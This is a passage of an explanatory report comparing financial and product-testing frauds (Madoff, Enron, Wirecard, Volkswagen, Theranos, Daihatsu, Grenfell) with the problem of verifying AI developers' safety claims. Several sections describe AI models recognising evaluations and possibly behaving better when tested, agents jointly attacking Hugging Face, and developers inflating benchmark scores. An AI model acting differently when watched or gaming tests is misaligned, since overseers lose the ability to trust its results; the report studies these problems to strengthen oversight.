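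If prosecutors are right about the shopping app Nate, its investors probably funded their own deception, because their money would have paid the contractors who made the app look automatic. In a less extreme case, a developer with a real product may make a false claim about what its model can do and attract enough investment to build a model that can do it. Nobody then has much reason to look into the original claim.

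### Conditions that the tests never met

A system can pass every test because it fails only in situations that the tests leave out. Suppose that 2% of customers' requests to an AI model are in a language that no tester used, and that the model gives dangerous answers to 10% of those requests. It will fail on 0.2% of all requests, or 20,000 out of 10 million. If the developer ran a million tests in English without a failure and applied the rule of three, it would expect at most 30 failures in the same 10 million requests.

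Testing a random sample of real requests would reveal this problem quickly. A sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one request in the missing language, and a sample of 1,500 has the same chance of including at least one failure. But the developer has no real requests to sample before release, and people find new uses for a product afterwards.

Tasks can also be longer in deployment than in testing. An AI agent that makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000 will complete 99% of ten-step tests without one, but it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a customer's 1,000-step job. Agents may also behave differently when they have real passwords or work together. A tester who studied one agent at a time might not foresee a group attack like the one on Hugging Face.

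Even testing a system on a perfect sample of real requests won't reveal a flaw that appears only when nobody is testing it. Some manufacturers have built defeat devices, which detect a test and make the product behave better during it, and an AI model may detect tests even if nobody designed it to. Running more tests won't expose the flaw if the system can detect those too and behaves well whenever it does.

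### How much fraud stays hidden

To estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected, Dyck and colleagues studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion and had to hire new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) all had strong incentives to look for old frauds at these companies.

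Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their figures imply that auditors helped to expose 7 cases among the Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the other companies (0.6%).

They then assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions are true, the real rate of fraud was 2.0% in both groups, and normal scrutiny caught 0.6/2.0 of it, or about 29%. A similar comparison of companies that had to correct their accounts gave 34%. Their best estimate, which combines the two results, is that normal scrutiny catches 33% of corporate fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

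From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (confidence interval 7% to 14%). Other researchers, using surveys and statistical models, have mostly reached figures between 10% and 18%, though they measured somewhat different kinds of misconduct.

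The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies has good support. They looked no more fraudulent on eight measures in the three years before the collapse, and between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups were caught at rates that did not differ significantly. But the 29% estimate depends on very few cases. If two of the seven frauds among Andersen's clients had gone undetected, the estimate would have been 41%. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it to 59%. The estimate based on corrected accounts uses 168 cases and barely changes when any one industry is left out.

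The extra scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds, which would mean that more fraud stays hidden than the paper estimates. But nervous new auditors may also have treated doubtful but honest accounting as misconduct, which would make normal scrutiny look worse than it is. The paper also gets its 10% figure by applying a detection rate for accounting problems to all kinds of securities fraud. Using its separate detection rate for securities fraud, 47%, would give about 7%.

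The fraud in all these cases is alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict and no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. The data come from large American companies around the time of Enron, mostly from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. The study is good evidence that most corporate fraud went uncaught in that period, but it doesn't justify multiplying the number of known AI cases by three, because nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI developers.

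*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Financial statement fraud, the closest of these crimes to a developer's false claim about its system, lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. About 5% of frauds lasted more than five years.

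These figures come from a survey that asked each investigator about the largest case they had recently completed. They leave out undetected frauds, many of which may have lasted longer. But asking for the largest case probably favours long frauds, because losses grow with time. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

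Organisations detected fraud faster when they were looking for it. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those that came to light only when the police got in touch. This may be partly because the frauds that monitoring catches are easier to find.

### When a long record is good evidence

A company with ten good years behind it often deserves more trust than one with none, but the record's value depends on how likely it would have been if the company's claim were false. A long record is excellent evidence against a flaw that would have shown up often. If the hidden strategy had a 50% chance of ruin each year instead of 5%, ten clean years would lower an investor's suspicion from 20% to about 0.02%.

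The number of chances to fail therefore matters more than the number of years. A customer who has given a coding model 100,000 tasks and checked the results knows a lot about how often it makes mistakes on similar tasks. But ten years without a catastrophe amount to only ten yearly trials, which is compatible with a 26% chance of catastrophe each year.

A record without complaints is also weaker evidence when failures can go unnoticed. If users notice only one failure in ten, then 1,000 uses without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 uses that someone checked without finding a failure, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The evidence is even weaker if the company can keep complaints private.

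A record of success is stronger evidence if it includes the conditions that would expose the flaw. A fund that has paid out half of its balances in a bad year has passed a test that would have destroyed the Ponzi scheme in the table. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a period in which skilled attackers tried to misuse it and outsiders could see the results. The record also has to cover the system people use now. When a developer replaces a model or gives it new tools, the old record supports only claims about what stayed the same.

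An overseer who can look inside a system may not need a long track record. An investor with a list of Capital Decimation Partners' trades could have seen in the first month that a crash would ruin it. Foster and Young therefore advise skilled managers to reveal more about their strategies and risks, since their returns can't distinguish them from unskilled managers.

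## How did financial frauds pass their audits?

Bernard Madoff's investment firm and the German payments company Wirecard passed checks for years because the checkers relied on evidence that came through the people they were checking. At the American energy company Enron, by contrast, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had doubts about the accounts and approved them anyway. Outsiders saw serious problems at all three companies long before they collapsed.

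### Madoff's missing trades

Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm in New York and also managed money for investors. The money-management business was a Ponzi scheme. He claimed to earn steady returns with a strategy called split-strike conversion, in which the manager buys shares in large companies along with put options, which limit the loss if the shares fall. The manager pays for the puts by selling call options, which give away any gain above a certain level. Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

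Madoff's strategy is genuine, but it could not have produced the results he reported. Suppose a share costs $100, the put covers losses below $97 and the call gives away gains above $103. If the share falls to $98, the investor loses $2, because the put pays out only below $97. An investor who follows the strategy should lose money in many of the months when the market falls, but Madoff reported hardly any losing months. He would have needed to sell his shares before almost every fall, without his sales moving the market.

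Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, worked out that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud after his employer asked him to match Madoff's returns. He sent versions of his complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, 2001 and 2005. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, described the agency's response in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). In the 2005 complaint, Markopolos listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". One red flag was the unrealistic volume of options Madoff claimed to trade. Employees of another investment firm had made the same point in e-mails that SEC examiners found in 2004. The employees reasoned that the options exchange was too small for the trades Madoff described, and that he could not have found enough private parties to take the other side.

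In all, the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. It carried out three examinations and two investigations in response, but never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was trading. Kotz describes several times when it came close:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of the shares that brokers hold. They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC.
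- For the examination that began in late 2003, staff drafted a letter asking an industry regulator, the NASD, for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In 2005, examiners asked Barclays, the bank that Madoff said handled his European trades, about his account. Barclays replied that the account showed no recent transactions. The official who received the reply did not follow it up.
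- Enforcement staff later asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. It told them that he held none, and they took no further steps.

In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC) and expected them to discover his fraud by checking it. According to ABA Journal, he thought it was "game over" and that they would call DTC on Monday morning, but they never did.

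For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants eventually compared Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund with records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC). According to the paperwork, the fund owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed that Madoff's whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, and most of these probably belonged to his legitimate trading business.

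Even this gap did not prove fraud. Madoff had told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and the American records would have missed those trades. He also claimed that on some days the fund held only US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions could have kept for him. An examiner who asked DTC about the fund's shares on one of those days would have learned nothing. The consultants concluded that the comparison would have raised a significant red flag, and that further inquiry would probably have uncovered the scheme. Kotz was more certain that it would have. The consultants' more cautious conclusion is safer, though the European explanation was weak because few American shares traded in Europe at that hour.

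The examiners missed the fraud partly because they suspected Madoff of a different one, front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change. The theory was reasonable because front-running would have explained high returns, but it depended on the trades being real. When the examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, they asked him to explain them. He told one team that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". The examiners also did not pursue two complaints that questioned the independence of his outside auditor. The auditor, who ran a tiny firm in the suburbs, later admitted that he had not done proper audits.

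Kotz found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the SEC's staff, but he found that their work helped Madoff, who reassured hesitant investors by telling them the SEC had examined him. Several private firms had refused to invest, even though they had no legal power to demand his records. The fraud ended in December 2008, when clients caught in the financial crisis asked for more money than Madoff had, and he confessed.

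### Enron's partnerships

Enron supported its claims of fast-growing profits and manageable debts with special-purpose entities, which are companies that exist for a narrow task such as owning one power plant. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could keep such an entity's debts off its own accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital and bore a real risk of losing it. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran partnerships called LJM that did business with Enron, so he had an interest in both sides of the deals.

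After the scandal broke, a committee of Enron's board examined the deals. Its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) shows how Enron used the partnerships to create profits. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Enron bought back the assets in five of seven sales, sometimes within months. The partnerships claimed a profit on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Other entities were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but they relied on Enron's own shares to pay. If the investments and the share price fell together, these entities could not cover the losses. The committee found that such deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2001.

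Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) puts its fees from the partnerships at $5.7 million, so Andersen was auditing arrangements that it had also been paid to advise on. An internal e-mail from February 2001 suggests that Andersen was worried about Enron's disclosures. The committee concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties and had not told the board about its concerns over Enron's controls.

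Andersen (2002) dismissed the committee's report as a "self-review" meant to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. The criticism had some merit, because Winokur had been on Enron's board when it approved the partnerships. But this doesn't explain why Andersen approved accounts that its own staff had doubts about. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored problems to keep a valuable client. The fees gave Andersen a motive, but we can't tell from them how much it influenced each decision.

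An independent check might have exposed one of Enron's entities, Chewco. Barclays had lent money that was supposed to count as outside capital, but a side agreement secured part of it with $6.6 million in cash, so too little of the money was at risk. Andersen said that Enron had hidden the agreement. If so, a letter asking Barclays to confirm all the terms of the loan could have revealed it. Such a letter would not have helped with the deals backed by Enron's shares, because Andersen already knew how they worked.

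Some of the earliest doubts about Enron came from people who had only public documents. In September 2000, Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal wrote that energy traders were booking profits based on their own estimates of what long-term contracts would earn. The short seller James Chanos read the article and then Enron's filings. He noticed that Enron earned a poor return on its capital and that its executives were selling shares, and began betting against the company. In March 2001, Bethany McLean asked in Fortune how Enron made its money, and got no clear answer. Chanos stood to gain if the share price fell, but anyone could check his reasoning against the same filings.

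In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, told the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay referred the matter to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals. The firm agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting and advised that a wider investigation was unnecessary. In October, reporters at The Wall Street Journal revealed details of Fastow's partnerships, and the SEC began asking questions. Enron corrected several years of accounts in November and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

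Fastow pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. Andersen's employees had shredded large numbers of Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had almost entirely closed.

### Wirecard's 1.9 billion euros

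Wirecard processed card payments. It claimed to earn much of its money through partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly handled payments for it where it had no licence. Three partners accounted for most of its operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. Wirecard said that trustees in Asia held the cash from this business in bank accounts.

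To confirm a bank balance, an auditor normally writes to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had failed for several years to do this for an account in Singapore that supposedly held up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. Wirecard had chosen the trustee, so the trustee was less independent than it could appear, and a forged statement could reach EY without the bank ever seeing it.

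The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in early 2019 it published a whistleblower's allegations of forged contracts in Singapore. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists over suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after Wirecard collapsed.

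BaFin had a legitimate reason to investigate Wirecard's critics, since short sellers can profit by spreading false rumours. But the critics' motives had no bearing on whether Wirecard's customers existed. In October 2019 the Financial Times reported that one partner's supposed customers included businesses that had closed or had never heard of Wirecard. An outsider could have checked some of those names by phone.

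Wirecard's supervisory board then hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to do a special audit. KPMG finished its *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) on 27 April, after six months. Almost all the documents it received were electronic, so it could not tell whether they were authentic. NZ Herald reports that KPMG had to rely on minutes of meetings and screenshots from the partners' systems to check the volume of transactions. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists confirmations of balances among the evidence, but these had come from the partners and trustees. KPMG also asked Wirecard's managers to declare that they had given it everything. According to Smith, they had not made this declaration when the investigation ended.

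KPMG reported that it could not verify Wirecard's partner business, and Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* puts the unverified revenue at €1 billion. But Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no evidence that the company had falsified its accounts. This was misleading because KPMG had been unable to get the evidence needed to settle the question. Markus Braun, the chief executive, told journalists that there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances.

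By the time EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, Wirecard claimed that the money was in two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted the banks, they said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

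A court in Munich is still deciding who was responsible. Braun says he knew nothing and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a former executive who fled in 2020, stole the proceeds of a real business. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the trial had produced no sign that the partner business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

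### Would honest firms have raised the same alarms?

The complaints about Madoff, which look impossible to miss in hindsight, received a 450-page report because he turned out to be a fraud. Complaints about honest funds don't get that kind of study. To judge how strongly the warnings pointed to fraud, the SEC would have needed to know how often honest firms attract similar ones, and there is no good estimate of that rate.

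Suppose that 10 of 1,000 investment firms are frauds, and that a regulator receives serious complaints about 9 of them and about 10% of the 990 honest firms. Of the 108 firms with complaints, 99 are honest. If the regulator treated every complaint as proof, it would wrongly label those 99 firms as frauds. An examiner who assumes that each complaint is mistaken will be right 92% of the time.

Now suppose the regulator asks an independent record-keeper to confirm the holdings of all 108 firms. If the check flags all 9 frauds and 2% of the honest firms, the regulator is left with about 11 suspects, 9 of them guilty. Although the complaints were too weak to convict anyone, they justified sending 108 letters. The SEC could reasonably doubt Markopolos, but it should still have made the check.

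Some warning signs are also much less likely than others to be false alarms. Many honest funds have smooth returns, at least for a while, but no honest fund claims to trade more options than the market can supply. Similarly, an honest payments company should have few customers who deny knowing it. Examiners could have checked the reported trades and customers first, since both claims were specific enough to test.

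A complainant's standing mattered less than whether anyone tested the complaint without relying on the accused. BaFin did treat Wirecard's critics as suspects, and some SEC staff thought Markopolos was a competitor looking for a reward. But the SEC also mishandled the 2003 complaint from a respected hedge fund manager, and Watkins was a senior employee who took her concerns straight to the chairman.

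Independent confirmation would probably have exposed Madoff and Wirecard years earlier, at little cost. In Madoff's case, only regulators and market institutions could get the trading data, so his investors and their auditors could not have checked it themselves. Examiners also had to act on the replies they received, and Madoff's fraud continued after two of them showed no activity. In Enron's case, the auditor had to be willing to lose the company as a client.

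### Who holds the records for an AI model?

An AI overseer can sometimes check a developer's claims directly with third parties, as EY eventually did with the Philippine banks. If a developer says that an outside laboratory tested its model and found nothing alarming, the overseer can ask the laboratory for its full results and the test conditions. A cloud provider's billing records can help check how much computing power went into training a model. A company that an AI agent has attacked will have its own logs, as Hugging Face did. In each case, the third party should send its records straight to the overseer, and the developer should not choose which ones.

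These sources may be less independent than a bank. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the companies that supply the computing power may lose money if the developer looks bad. A small testing laboratory may depend on the developer for its next contract. And if testers can reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer controls what they see, as Wirecard's trustee did with the auditors.

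The comparison fails for the claim that a model is safe. A bank records each balance because it owes the money, whether or not an auditor asks. No outside party has a record of what a model would do for a determined attacker, or in a situation that nobody has tried. Even the developer may not know, so an overseer has to produce the evidence by testing the model. Unlike a bank balance, a model's behavior may also change when the model detects a test.

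## How did manufacturers pass tests their products should have failed?

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. The American blood-testing company Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. The Japanese carmaker Daihatsu put special parts in crash-test cars, and the makers of cladding and insulation used on London's high-rise buildings hid bad fire-test results. These products existed, unlike Wirecard's missing money, and they usually had a test result or certificate.

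### Volkswagen's defeat device

In an American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance. The schedule covers 11.04 miles in about 31 minutes. According to kellenbetts's *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched*, Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, a car's wheels turn without anyone steering. If the readings matched a test, the software switched on the full emissions controls. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put this software, known as a defeat device, in about 11 million cars between 2009 and 2015.

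Each year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked a few dozen cars that were already on sale, but these checks raised no alarm about Volkswagen. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the work with an award of about $69,000, according to the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019).

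Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides over five road routes, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. They identified the cars only by letters. Both cars passed easily in a Californian government laboratory. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, so its emissions on the road were roughly 30 to 70 times higher than in the laboratory.

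The researchers had scanned the cars for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have improved the results because warm engines normally pollute less than cold ones. The third car, a BMW X5, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

The road tests did not prove cheating. The BMW emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly route, and the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, later told WVU Today (2017) that he would not be surprised by road emissions three or four times those in the laboratory. The gap between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions was far bigger, but the researchers had tested only three cars and warned against generalising from them.

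Volkswagen took another 16 months to admit the truth. Regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the gap. In August 2015, a Volkswagen manager lied to Californian officials, following a script that senior colleagues had approved. That month, another employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials about the device. The company confessed in September, about six years after it began installing the software.

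### Theranos and its borrowed machines

Theranos claimed it could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a finger. It began offering them to the public in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013. *USA v. Holmes* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling, upheld the fraud convictions of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. According to the ruling, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but only ever ran 12 of them on its own analyser, the Edison. It ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

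When investors and other important guests visited Theranos, staff put them in a room with a device that seemed to test their blood but was running a "null protocol". Staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes also added the logos of drug companies, including Pfizer, to favourable reports about the technology and described the reports as independent validation. An investor could have found out that this was false by asking Pfizer.

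American laboratories have to take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples and checks their answers. They must handle these samples as they would a patient's, according to BTW Media. Former employees alleged that Theranos may have cheated by running the samples on conventional machines instead of its own Edison device (Fortune, 2015). Theranos said its technology was too unusual for the standard samples. It instead compared the Edison with a commercial machine in its own laboratory, so it controlled both the samples and the records.

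Federal inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) visited Theranos's laboratory in December 2013, soon after the Walgreens launch. Prosecutors later said the company had led inspectors that year along a route that included only other companies' machines. CMS returned unannounced in late 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

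CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) listed five serious failures at Theranos, covering blood-cell testing, the laboratory's analytic systems and its staff. The list did not include cheating on proficiency tests, so that allegation remains unproven. The inspectors did find that Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, months after it began using the device on patients' samples. Fortune (2016) reports that 29% of the device's quality-control checks in October 2014 fell outside Theranos's acceptable range, but the company kept using it. MD+DI (2016) reports a failure rate of 87% for one hormone test.

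Theranos's own checks had produced the evidence against the Edison at least a year before inspectors found it in the company's records. Results from commercial machines could also be inaccurate. On a Siemens machine, four out of five proficiency results for troponin, a sign of heart damage, were unacceptable.

Theranos replied that the finding of immediate jeopardy applied to only one area of the laboratory's work. In 2016 it threw out two years of Edison results (Huddleston, 2016, *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results*). A jury convicted Holmes on four charges of defrauding investors, acquitted her of defrauding patients, and could not agree on three other charges. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

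Walgreens could see without an inspection that many customers were giving blood from a vein, although Theranos's main selling point was that a finger prick would do. This was one of the reasons Walgreens cut back its expansion plans.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

In April 2023 Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), an independent committee then found 174 more irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 vehicle models and three engines. Fortune (2023) reports that the earliest of these dated from 1989 and that they became more common from 2014.

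In some crash tests, Daihatsu used airbag control units that differed from those in the cars it sold, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. It also submitted false reports on headrest impact tests and on test speeds, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*.

Under type approval, governments judge a whole car model by tests on a few examples. This works only if the examples match the cars customers will buy and the reports accurately describe the tests. When Daihatsu violated either condition, the paperwork could still look normal. An official would have had to retest a car from a showroom to see the difference.

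Accident records would have done little to expose the false tests. A driver may never have a crash that sets off the side airbags, and will not know how the test car performed. The cars may have been safe, but because the tests were false, the certificates were no longer evidence of that. Investigators later found that the airbag units used in the tests met industry standards, although the side-collision results of two models may not have complied with the law. Toyota knew of no accidents linked to the problem. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models until regulators had cleared them again.

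### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of cladding and insulation was one reason the tower was clad in combustible materials. The inquiry could not convict anyone, but it examined the companies' internal emails and test records.

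Arconic made the cladding panels, two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into hanging boxes called cassettes. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a French laboratory tested both forms in December 2004. The riveted panels got a Class B fire rating, but the laboratory had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat.

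Arconic treated the cassette result as a fluke and did not repeat the test at the time. It told customers that the panels were Class B, without mentioning that this applied only to the riveted form and not to cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Even the riveted result was doubtful, since an Arconic manager later wrote in an email that the company had got it by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant because he refused to testify.

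Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, needed its foam to pass a test of a complete wall. In May 2014 it put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places in the test wall, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, knew about the boards but left them out of its report. Celotex then advertised the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

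A rival, Kingspan, relied on a single 2005 test of a wall that was not typical of real buildings. It changed the composition of its foam the next year, and walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the foam and did not withdraw its claims about tall buildings until October 2020.

Both Arconic and Kingspan had certificates from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial organisation that builders trusted to check products. Arconic withheld the cassette test from the BBA, but the BBA also let manufacturers suggest the wording of certificates, and it renewed Arconic's certificate without getting the new information it had repeatedly asked for. The inquiry found that the BBA was both a victim of dishonesty and too eager to keep its customers. UKAS, which accredited the certifiers, also relied too much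 on their honesty, so its accreditation provided little additional checking.

### Four weaknesses and their remedies

Each of these cases involved several weaknesses. The table gives the clearest example of each weakness, with a remedy that worked or that authorities adopted later.

| Weakness | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable test | Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory schedule | Emissions tests on ordinary roads |
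| Specimen chosen by the maker | Daihatsu crashed cars with different airbag units | New clearance by regulators before sales resumed |
| Certifier dependent on the maker | The BBA accepted Kingspan's wording | A national regulator for construction products |
| No check in use | Theranos kept using the Edison after failed quality checks | Unannounced inspection of the laboratory and its records |

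The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new car models in 2017. A European working group was already preparing such tests before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). The ICCT later reviewed results for diesel cars made before the requirement and found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. It considered defeat devices likely in these cars, but it set the thresholds for "suspicious" itself, and a suspicious result does not prove that a manufacturer cheated.

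Road tests are harder to recognise than laboratory tests, but their results are harder to compare because weather, hills and traffic affect them. Regulators therefore have to allow a margin of error, which a manufacturer can exploit. The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EPA kept its laboratory test and warned manufacturers in September 2015 that it might add tests to look for defeat devices. The warning makes cheating riskier even if the EPA runs few extra tests, because a manufacturer cannot program a car for a test it does not know about.

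Checking products taken from shops would catch parts or ingredients that differ from those in the tested specimen, as happened at Daihatsu and Kingspan. It would not catch what Celotex did, because the foam was genuine and the boards around it made the wall pass. The buyer would need a full description of the tested wall to catch that. Checking products also would not reveal a failed test that the maker had kept quiet about, such as Arconic's. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, which would make hiding a failure a clear breach of the rules.

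Public regulators can also fail, even though they don't depend on manufacturers for business. The British government saw panels like Arconic's burn violently in a 2001 test and never published the results. After the Grenfell Tower fire, it banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new high-rise flats in England. A ban is easier to enforce than a fire-test requirement because an inspector only has to identify the material.

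### From cars to AI models

An overseer can copy the West Virginia study by using an AI model as an ordinary customer and comparing its behaviour with the developer's test results. Some gap is normal, as it was with the cars, so the overseer needs to know how much similar models vary between testing and use. A carmaker cannot easily swap a car for a cleaner one after selling it, but most AI customers send their requests to the developer's computers. A developer that recognised the overseer's account could give it a safer model, so the overseer needs accounts that the developer cannot identify.

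An AI developer could do something close to what Celotex did with its boards by testing a model behind a strict filter and selling it with a weaker one, or with none. Kingspan's old certificate resembles a safety result that a developer keeps quoting after changing the model. Both are reasons to check that the system on sale is the one that was tested.

Measuring the result is harder for AI. Nitrogen oxide emissions have a legal limit, and the Jetta exceeded it on every route, so a few drives were enough to reveal the problem. Experts might disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous, and a few conversations would probably miss dangerous answers if they were rare.

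The biggest difference between Volkswagen's case and AI is how the flaw can arise. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's defeat device, and kellenbetts reports that more than 40 people at the company knew about it at some point. One colleague called the approach "indefensible" in writing in 2008. Investigators could look for emails, lines of code and witnesses. If an AI model learns to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, there may be no such evidence.

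Kellenbetts compares Volkswagen's software to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic reported internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 7.6% of the exchanges the company examined, often without saying so. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a defeat device must also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. The 7.6% figure covers signs of recognition (evaluation awareness) and does not show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result.

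The West Virginia researchers compared how the same cars behaved in two settings, so they did not need to know what anyone at Volkswagen intended. This method can also expose a difference in behaviour that an AI model learned by accident, but only if the model does not detect that the second setting is also a test.

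## How can AI test results be made to look better than the system is?

A developer can get a flattering test score without falsifying anything. It can report the best of many tries, train its model on the test questions, or choose a favourable test setup or way of counting cheating. It can also show an overseer a fairer-looking substitute for the system that makes the real decisions. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Several of these can happen by accident, so an inflated score does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

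### Reporting the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who type a request and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 10 private versions from Google between January and March 2025, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

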